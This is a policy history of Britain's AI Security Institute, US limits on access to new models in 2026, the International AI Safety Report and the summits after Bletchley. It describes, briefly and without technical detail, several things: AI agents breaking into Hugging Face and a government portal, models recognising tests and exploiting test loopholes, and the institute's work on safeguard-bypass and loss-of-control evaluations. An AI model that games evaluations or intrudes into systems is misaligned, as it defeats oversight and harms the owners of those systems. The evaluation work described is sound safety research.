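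Four days before the Lords heard about Mythos and Fable, the American government showed how quickly it could take such models away. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes what happened. On 12 June the Department of Commerce invoked a rarely used power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign staff inside the United States. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. After private negotiations, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

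Although the order was not aimed at British testers, it showed that Washington could decide, without consulting its allies, which foreigners could use an American model, and that the company would comply at once.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and AISI was not one of them. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. British officials feared a wider "protectionist shift" among American companies. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the original *Financial Times* report, some in Whitehall suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody had confirmed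 it.

The Cabinet Office answered that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week. This was a fair point, since it showed that not every American laboratory had denied AISI access, but the Cabinet Office did not explain why Anthropic had.

Some MPs were already uneasy. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. She also objected to Clifford, who had helped negotiate the 2023 summit, taking what she called a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic while continuing to chair a public research funder. Three days later, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry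 de Zoete, that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its meeting request.

De Zoete acknowledged in a letter that month that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes AISI's explanation that, at the time of release, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, De Zoete pointed to the Astra test and wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that marked a jump in the whole industry's capabilities. AISI's explanation was accurate but incomplete. In June ministers had boasted of access that almost nobody else had, and now AISI was in the same position as every other foreign organisation.

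Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. He added that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" because "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

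The official's reason has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in software endangers any system whose owner has not yet fixed them, and each additional government with a copy gives thieves another target. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted that Australia had disclosed, the day before Politico's report, that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal in June. But the reason better explains a delay of weeks than a decision to treat Britain like any other foreign country after two years of joint work.

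It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did, but Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to be following the request. Anthropic declined to comment, and Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, says the company gave AISI no explanation. Anthropic's launch announcement had said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". American pressure is the most likely explanation, because that statement makes little sense if Anthropic alone was deciding who could have the model.

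The timing embarrassed Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York presenting Britain as an "honest broker" between nations and proposing a leading role for AISI in AI safety. His officials played down the damage. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model besides that one.

### The resumption of 12 October

Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models" again. The *Telegraph* had reported the American change of mind a day earlier and attributed it to his lobbying. In his speech at Imperial College London, Narayan also mentioned talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

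Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the *Telegraph*'s. By then AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for about six weeks since its launch, and Narayan did not say that AISI had since received it. The only model he named was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had already announced on 30 September. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported White House request. The government therefore offered no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic had resumed early access, though it may have had good reasons not to discuss unreleased products.

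NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when a journalist asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that the agreements with developers remained voluntary.

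### How well voluntary access has worked

The best argument for the voluntary approach is its speed. AISI tested an unreleased Anthropic model about seven months after the institute launched. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025. A British law begun after Bletchley would have had to define a frontier model, give somebody powers over it and survive a change of government, while definitions in the field went out of date within a year or two. The repair in 2026 was also quick, because ministers only had to persuade people.

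The second argument is trust, which is harder to measure. A company that expects a fine will send its lawyers and show the regulator only what the law requires. A company that expects useful advice may show testers a model with its safeguards removed, explain how it trained the model, or admit a problem it has not solved. AISI can also draw on what Britain's security services know about terrorists and hostile states. Developers cannot buy that knowledge, so they have a reason to keep working with AISI.

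These are good reasons to expect a willing company to cooperate, and after a poor start, the record from 2024 to mid-2026 mostly supports them. They do not apply to unwilling companies, as several seem to have been in the spring of 2024, when AISI could only wait or draw public attention to the problem. Trust has also made the government discreet. Parliament learned about the gap over Mythos 5.1 only after the press had reported it, and the public still cannot tell from official statements which companies are giving AISI access.

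The events of 2026 are weaker evidence for legislation than the reported refusals of 2024, because those companies were selling to the British public. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would put pressure on a company that wanted British customers. It would not have pressured Anthropic, which was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain. If Washington had issued a formal order, as it did in June, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments and would surely have obeyed its own.

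Britain's difficulty in 2026 was that it depended on the United States. This dependence was already implicit in the testing statement, which gave the lead to the country where a model was developed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to put more effort into work that does not depend on early access, such as helping British testing firms grow and developing ways to verify what AI agents have done. That would make AISI less vulnerable, but it would not make up for the loss if nobody outside America could examine a dangerous model before it was in use.

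In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the speech that announced the resumption, Narayan (2026) compared AISI's work to that of the factory inspectorate, which Parliament created in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports building expertise before writing more rules, as Britain has done since 2023. But the 1833 Act also gave inspectors the right to enter any mill, whereas AISI still has to be invited to test a company's models.

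## Setting up the AI Safety Institute

The Taskforce was a temporary team, and in 2023 ministers had to decide what should follow it. They could have worked towards an international body, created a regulator with legal powers, or made the Taskforce a permanent research institute inside government. They chose the institute, which Sunak announced on 26 October and launched on the last day of the summit. Because of that choice, AISI needs a company's invitation to test the company's models.

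An international body would have had the most authority abroad. Governments that distrusted British or American tests might have accepted joint ones, and several countries could have shared the cost. But they would first have had to agree on its members, budget and location, and Britain had needed to soften even a non-binding declaration to get it accepted. The institute's founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), also says that national security tests require "very sensitive knowledge", which governments would be reluctant to share with a body of dozens of member states.

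A regulator could have demanded access to models and blocked releases, but Parliament would first have had to pass a law giving it those powers. Sunak had just refused to rush into regulating a technology that was not yet well understood. Putting research before regulation was reasonable in 2023. But the models keep changing, so officials never finish learning about them, and a government can always say it is too early for a law.

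The institute was the quickest option. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the Taskforce had spent four months building its first team, and ministers only had to make the Taskforce permanent. They could do that in time for the summit without a treaty or an Act of Parliament.

### What AISI could and could not do

On 2 November the Technology Secretary sent the founding document to a House of Lords committee with a covering letter, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. DSIT gave it three functions:

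- to develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems
- to carry out basic research on AI safety
- to pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public, on a voluntary basis

The early evaluations were to cover four areas.

| Area | Examples of what testers look for |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities, which can serve good or harmful ends | Help with cyber-crime, weapons or large disinformation campaigns |
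| Effects on society | Bias, manipulation, loss of privacy, damage to democracy |
| Safety and security of the system | Ways round its safeguards, poor protection of its weights |
| Loss of control | Ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to stop it |

The institute's remit was broader than the summit's agenda. It included bias and privacy problems, which Britain had mostly left to other forums. Ministers dropped bias from the institute's focus when they renamed it in February 2025.

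DSIT said that AISI was "not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. It would not be responsible for decisions to release models, and it would not certify any system as safe. It also had no right of access to models. Companies had promised the Taskforce priority access, but DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

The institute was right not to issue safety certificates, because testers can miss a dangerous ability, and a company could use a government certificate to deflect blame if its model later caused harm. The institute's lack of any right to test models had no such scientific justification and followed from the government's decision not to legislate.

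Ministers also gave the institute a narrower job than the Taskforce had. The Taskforce had been responsible for safety, for finding new uses for AI in public services, and for strengthening Britain's AI industry. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that DSIT kept the other two tasks. AISI's testers therefore did not have to promote the technology they were examining, although their department still did.

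### Staff, money and computing power

The Taskforce had started with £100 million. The founding document promised the institute annual funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. DSIT did not state the amount.

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 researchers and had appointed Jade Leung as chief technology officer, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. By March 2026 it had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). The two staff figures may not cover quite the same jobs, but the team had roughly tripled in less than two years. Many recruits came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's September 2026 column *AI oversight*.

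The column put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and also mentioned £240 million that the government gave it in 2025. The two figures are consistent if the £240 million covers between three and four years. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million, nearly two years' budget at that rate. HM Treasury said in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the money would pay for tests of new systems and for technical standards. It did not say how many years the money would cover, so the annual increase is still unclear.

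The founding document also promised AISI priority on Britain's public AI research computers, because the institute needs computing power to run large numbers of tests and do its own research on models. These computers included Isambard-AI, a planned supercomputer at Bristol that DSIT expected to be among the most powerful in Europe. The university launched it in July 2025, 20 months after the document was published. The value of AISI's priority in pounds is hard to estimate because DSIT did not reserve a particular share of the machine for the institute.

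The Associated Press (2026) reported on 30 November that AISI's American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. That ratio implies about $80 million for AISI, close to the £66 million given in the column.

The comparison exaggerates Britain's advantage, however, because the United States can also test AI under existing military rules, according to IT Pro's *Reports*, and its government has legal authority over the companies. In September 2026 the United States, despite having the smaller testing agency, was deciding when Britain could see new American models.

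### How AISI tests a model

Buckley (2024) explained in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, written for the trade association techUK, that AISI's first milestone was a process for evaluating the next generation of models. Testers start with a harm, such as a serious cyber-attack, and work out what abilities a model would need to cause it or help someone else cause it. They then design tasks that test for those abilities and have results they can check. Some tasks are questions that only a trained chemist or biologist could answer, while others take place on a practice computer network the testers built.

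The testers then set up the model, often with tools such as a command line. They let it attempt each task several times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Software or human experts mark the attempts. The testers compare the score with those of earlier models or of people with a known level of skill, since a score of 50% means little by itself.

AISI built Inspect, a program for running such tests, and released it to the public in May 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, a way to present them to the model and a rule for marking the answers, and can then run the same test on many models. This makes it easier for another laboratory to repeat a test and check the result.

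In safeguard testing, the testers already know what the model can do and try to get it to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. DSIT planned to use methods ranging from attacks on a whole system to close study of a single safeguard.

A model may do poorly on a capability test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out, for example by giving it the wrong tools. DSIT acknowledged this "evaluation-capability gap" in 2023 and made it a subject for research. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because one success is enough to show that a model can do something.

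### Results AISI has published

The institute published its first results in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. In April it had tested models on cyber security, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. These models were already public, so the tests showed that AISI could run evaluations but did not yet provide an early warning.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models over several years. AISI had sorted its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that could require up to ten years of experience. The length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.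 In software engineering, the share of hour-long tasks that models finished rose from under 5% to over 40% in two years.

These figures are good evidence of a rapid trend, because AISI measured old and new models on tasks of similar difficulty, but weaker evidence of how much harm anyone could do. A criminal needs to complete many tasks in a row, often while people try to stop him, and a model that succeeds half the time on each task will usually fail somewhere in a long sequence.

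AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps, and a model has to complete them all. AISI reported the first complete runs in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%), but they show that a model could now carry out the whole sequence. Because the network was simulated, the result does not show how often the model would succeed against a real organisation with staff watching for intruders.

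The eight-month doubling time is already out of date as a forecast, since models in 2026 have improved faster on the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks. The institute returned to the subject in May 2026 with *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Some of AISI's work doesn't concern attacks. In June 2026 it published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. RealityTest bases its questions on how real users probe a system's identity and covers five languages, in text and speech. A month earlier, AISI had published a report on whether AI systems will become harder for people to oversee.

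### Institutes in other countries

Britain called AISI the first state-backed organisation of its kind, but Harris announced the American institute in the same week. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, described Britain, the United States and Singapore as setting up such bodies at about the same time. Britain cannot claim that the summit inspired the American institute, because the Americans had told British officials about their plans months before. However, the Taskforce had been working since the summer and may have influenced them.

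Britain has a better claim to have influenced the institutes that came later. In November 2025 Mando Rachovitsa, a law professor at the University of Nottingham, counted seven besides Britain's: those of the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa considered Britain's the only well-resourced one. A year later Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted similar organisations in ten other countries and wrote that Britain had often helped set them up. Australia's institute follows Britain's voluntary approach and agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with AISI. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect.

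In 2024 governments linked their institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which shares resources and runs joint tests. Britain co-led the second and third joint testing exercises, in which the United States did not take part. By then both Britain and the Trump administration had removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The two governments also proposed a new name for the network, and Rachovitsa reported that the other members rejected it. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the change in British and American policy by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

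The members later agreed on a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", which suggests a compromise. Britain has kept a leading position in the network, partly because it has more staff and money for joint tests than the other members. But Britain also helped to weaken the common purpose that had given the network its original name.

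### A durable institution without powers

There is a strong case that AISI is the summit's most durable result. The Declaration and the testing statement depend on governments and companies honouring them, whereas AISI has staff, a budget and work that continues whether or not ministers are paying attention. It has outlived the government that founded it and the department that first ran it, and is now part of the Cabinet Office. A Labour chancellor has increased the funding that a Conservative government began.

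Its advice also reaches the top of government. Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser while remaining AISI's chief technology officer. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He was arguing for the Manchester Compact, the international agreement he wants the G20 to reach in 2027. AISI published a letter to him from its directors on the same day.

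But the summit's role in creating AISI is less clear. The Taskforce existed before Sunak announced that Britain would host the summit, and he could have made it permanent at any time. The summit gave him a deadline and an audience. It also brought in the companies, whose agreement to government testing gave the new institute work to do.

AISI's lack of legal powers has drawn criticism since its first year. *Safety first?*, published in May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for AISI to work with sectoral regulators, test AI in the settings where people use it, and rely on statutory powers instead of voluntary agreements. Part of this criticism is unfair to AISI, which never undertook to certify anything as safe, but it is a fair criticism of the government,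 which gave no other body that job.

Two and a half years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached a similar conclusion while praising AISI's "invaluable work". It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models. The MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

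The MPs' last point is the most serious, because better access would not solve it. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. If AISI found that a company had broken its own rules, it could tell the company and ministers, but neither would have to act.

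AISI also has reasons to avoid such a confrontation beyond the risk of losing access to models. Many of its staff used to work for the companies. Their strict non-disclosure agreements protect trade secrets but also make it hard for outsiders to learn about a dispute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. This is a benefit if the companies fixed them, but the public cannot check how many were fixed. Companies can more easily accept a published result like the one for Mythos Preview, because evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence that it is powerful.

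The government's other dealings with these companies add to the difficulty. In the package that gave AISI its extra £120 million, the Treasury announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab is separate from AISI, and there is no evidence that the credits have influenced AISI's findings. But accepting support on that scale gives ministers another reason not to publicise findings critical of the donors.

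The MPs wanted a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to require independent checks, pause dangerous training and stop a release. AISI would supply the technical evidence. This would combine two of the options Britain had in 2023 and spare AISI from punishing companies whose trust it needs. The separation might be hard to maintain, though, because companies would have good reason to be more guarded with AISI if a regulator used AISI's tests to block a product.

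## The international scientific report and the later summits

Britain could fund AISI alone, but it needed other governments for the summit's scientific report on frontier AI, now called the International AI Safety Report, and for the summit series that grew out of the promise to keep meeting. Both still existed in December 2026. The report has stayed close to the subject Britain chose for Bletchley, but the summits had largely dropped it by their third meeting.

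### The mandate of 2 November 2023

Sunak proposed the report in his October speech, and the countries at Bletchley agreed to support it a week later. The host set out the terms in a chair's statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023):

- Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, would chair the work with a group of leading academics.
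- An advisory panel would represent the countries at the summit and other partners.
- The writers would summarise existing research on frontier AI and do none of their own.
- They would make no recommendations on policy or regulation.
- The report would appear before the next summit.
- Britain would provide the secretariat.

The statement lists the EU and 29 countries: the 28 countries of the Declaration, including the United States and China, plus Mexico. The government promised only one report, although it hoped to "sustain" a shared understanding as AI improved. No other country promised staff or money.

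Sunak said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had inspired the idea for the report. In both cases experts assess published studies and leave policy to ministers. But the IPCC's 195 member governments elect its leaders and approve each summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved the text can hardly dispute it later. Britain itself chose Bengio to lead the AI report, and the report's advisory panel cannot overrule him. This makes the AI report much faster to produce than the IPCC's full assessments, which take five years or more, and protects it from the kind of bargaining that softened the Declaration. The drawback is that no government has formally accepted its findings.

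### The editions

The writers had about six months to produce the interim edition, published in May 2024. Early that year Donelan and Bengio named a panel of 32, with members from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations, and the UK government gave the report a new title that included the words "AI Safety". According to the UK government, the writers marked where experts agreed or disagreed and where the evidence was uncertain. They found deep disagreement over how fast AI would improve and how likely people were to lose control of it. Bengio argued in Computer Weekly that this uncertainty was a reason for countries to work together.

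The first full edition of the report came out in January 2025, about a month later than the UK government had expected. About 100 experts contributed, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. They covered more than the frontier risks in the mandate. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* lists environmental damage, copyright infringement and loss of privacy among the risks they examined, along with chemical and biological attacks and the manipulation of public opinion. More than 30 countries, including France, China and the United States, backed the mandate, according to Electronic Specifier's *First International AI safety report*.

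Within nine months the writers had decided that an annual report was too slow, so in October 2025 *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) introduced a shorter "Key Update" to fill the gap. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed in November and reviewed technical safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during the year, but nobody could yet say how well the frameworks worked.

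The second full edition, published in February 2026, had more than 30 writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts, then the panel, senior advisers, companies and campaigners commented on a full draft, and the writers decided what to change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also found that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised that they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests. The second finding matters particularly to Britain, because testing before release was the main thing it had obtained from the companies at Bletchley.

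### The American withdrawal

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Of the 29 countries that supported the report in November 2023, it is the only one missing from the list of those that nominated panel members. New Zealand has been added, so the list still has 29 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), refers to "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate but does not show the change.

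The 2025 edition had named the American Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the next edition and then declined to support the final version. The department did not explain why. The Trump administration had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement only weeks before, so the reason is at least as likely to be a general dislike of international bodies as an objection to the findings.

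The US withdrawal did little practical harm to the research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the text, and many of the writers and advisers work at American universities. But the Bletchley report was supposed to give governments a common account of the risks, and the government with the most influence over frontier developers no longer supports it.

Britain still plays a large part in the report. The 2026 edition is Crown copyright, and nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work for AISI. The other five are at Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio is scientific adviser. Even Princeton, whose researchers contributed to the 2025 edition, described it on its website as a "U.K. government report".

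### How governments have used it

The international report makes no recommendations for governments to follow, so its influence is easier to see in the definitions and categories that officials have borrowed. Tanner and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, has incident-reporting rules that draw on the report and on a study done for the state. This is the clearest example of its use in law, although the US federal government has stopped supporting the report.

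According to the same account, unnamed participants in a private discussion claimed that the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. The categories are general enough that Chinese officials could have arrived at them independently.

Other governments have mostly publicised the findings. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* summarises them and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu. The state newspaper China Daily highlighted passages on China's safety framework and on voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Countries may find the report easy to support partly because each can emphasise the parts that suit it.

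### The United Nations panel

In 2023 Britain said the report would complement the work of the United Nations, which now has a scientific panel of its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a three-year mandate and 40 members from all five of the UN's regional groups. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states.

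According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments need evidence to manage AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio and colleagues had described almost the same "evidence dilemma" in February, which is unsurprising because Bengio helped to lead both projects. Like Britain's report, the panel's report made no policy recommendations.

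The 2026 International AI Safety Report covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous year's report had included. The narrower scope was closer to the report's original mandate and was meant to leave the broader effects of AI to the UN panel.

The division lasted about seven months. In September 2026 the UN panel presented the General Assembly with a report, prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face, on AI agents and loss of control. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel defined loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition is much plainer than the Declaration's "unintended issues of control". Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment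 that allowed it had come together in a real system that summer.

Britain can take some satisfaction that the United Nations is examining the danger Britain had struggled to describe in an agreed text. But the panel competes with Britain's report. The safety report covers frontier AI in more depth and has a longer record, while the panel can claim to speak to every government. If the panel keeps publishing on loss of control, ministers may ask why Britain should pay for a second assessment under much the same leadership.

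### Handing the summits to other hosts

Britain could have kept the discussions going by hosting every summit itself and controlling the agenda, but it would have paid for each one, and other countries might have seen the process as a British project. It could also have passed the subject to an existing organisation with its own staff and rules. But China was not a member of the OECD, and at the United Nations the discussion would probably have broadened at once to suit nearly 200 states.

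Britain co-hosted the next summit with South Korea, then handed the summits on to France. This was quick, shared the cost and gave two more governments a reason to make the process work.

Britain settled who would host the next two summits and roughly when, and that the scientific report would be ready for the next meeting. It also left the eight "more ambitious policies" for later discussion. But it had no say over what France would call its summit, whom it would invite or what text it would propose. The series had no charter, permanent staff or committee of past hosts. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government called the next two meetings "AI Safety Summits", but South Korea held the "AI Seoul Summit" and France the "AI Action Summit".

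Britain could have asked each host to reserve one session for the scientific report and another for companies to account for their promises. This would have been a modest request in November 2023, but a later French government could still have ignored it.

### What survived at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

| Summit | Place of frontier AI safety | United States and the main text | China and the main text |
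|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Main subject | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusivity | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Mostly in side events | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Part of one theme among seven | Signed | Signed |

For Seoul the table shows the ministers' statement.

Most of what Britain had started survived at Seoul, probably in part because Britain was co-host. Delegates had the interim report, ministers discussed thresholds for severe risks, and 16 companies made the safety commitments described earlier. Those commitments partly took up one of the eight policies, that a model should not go on sale until its developer can show it is safe.

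The French government shifted the focus of the Paris summit away from safety. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe a much larger event, with 100 countries, four days of scientific and cultural activities beforehand, and banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The official programme had no session to examine the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul.

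Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the Paris summit, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had moved discussion of the International AI Safety Report to "a back room". Other groups hurriedly arranged talks on security threats at hotels around the city. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found the discussion of present harms "notably muted". The summit made less room for risks of every kind, so it gave little satisfaction to the critics who had wanted Bletchley to deal with discrimination and surveillance. These accounts come from writers who work on AI safety and had reason to be disappointed, but they agree on the main facts.

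The closing statement barely referred to Bletchley's aims. According to a *Times* report that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, the United States insisted that it not mention existential risk, AI's effects on the environment or the United Nations, but still refused to sign. The statement called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain did not sign either. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

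India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused on development and access to the technology. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called safety and security "critical priorities", but linked them to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, supported the closing declaration, far more than at Bletchley. But the declaration was voluntary and committed its supporters to little on frontier risks. The Americans had refused to sign the Paris text a year earlier, and the mild wording of the Indian one probably made it easier for them to return.

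AI100, a long-running study of AI and society based at Stanford University, published an assessment on 10 November 2026. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, the assessment concluded that international talks on AI safety since Bletchley had brought no progress, that their declarations had no legal or normative force, and that attention had moved from safety to economic gain. The last point fairly describes Paris and New Delhi. "No progress" is too harsh if it includes Seoul, where companies accepted a commitment specific enough for outsiders to check.

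### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports a budget of about 6 million Swiss francs and the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the government will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, to save money.

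The agenda for the Swiss summit includes safety, along with the opportunities of AI and its legal framework. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reports a focus on "human-centered, trustworthy, and inclusive" development. In July, the minister Albert Rösti listed arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as dangers of AI. Britain had left most of these out of the Bletchley agenda.

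The summits are also getting further apart. Britain had hoped for a meeting every six months. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul and New Delhi a year after Paris, and Geneva will follow after 16 months.

Some of Bletchley's themes have since returned outside the summit series. Macron's own summit had played them down, but on 9 November 2026 he brought governments, including Britain's, and seven companies together remotely to support a call for independent evaluations, including tests for misuse and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers also agreed to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, though the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only four months earlier, so the incidents of 2026 probably did more than the summits to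 change Macron's priorities.

### Comparing the two designs

The report began with a written mandate, a named chair and a secretariat that Britain funded, while the summit series had only a promise to meet and the names of two hosts. This difference partly explains how the two developed.

The French government could sideline the report at its summit, but it could not rewrite it, delay it or choose another chair. Full editions appeared shortly before both the Paris and the New Delhi summits, whatever the hosts thought of the subject. The written mandate probably helped too. Bengio's writers shifted their focus away from frontier risks in 2025 and back to them in 2026, citing the Declaration's passage on those risks as a reason. Summit hosts had no equivalent text to guide them and had good reason to choose themes that suited their own economies and voters.

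The change of administration in January 2025 explains the American withdrawal better than the design does. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 and stopped backing the report a year later, even though the report had a mandate and a secretariat. The change of administration might also have wrecked a summit series with a charter and a permanent staff. The members of the international network of safety institutes had staff and budgets, but the American and British governments still tried to change the network's purpose.

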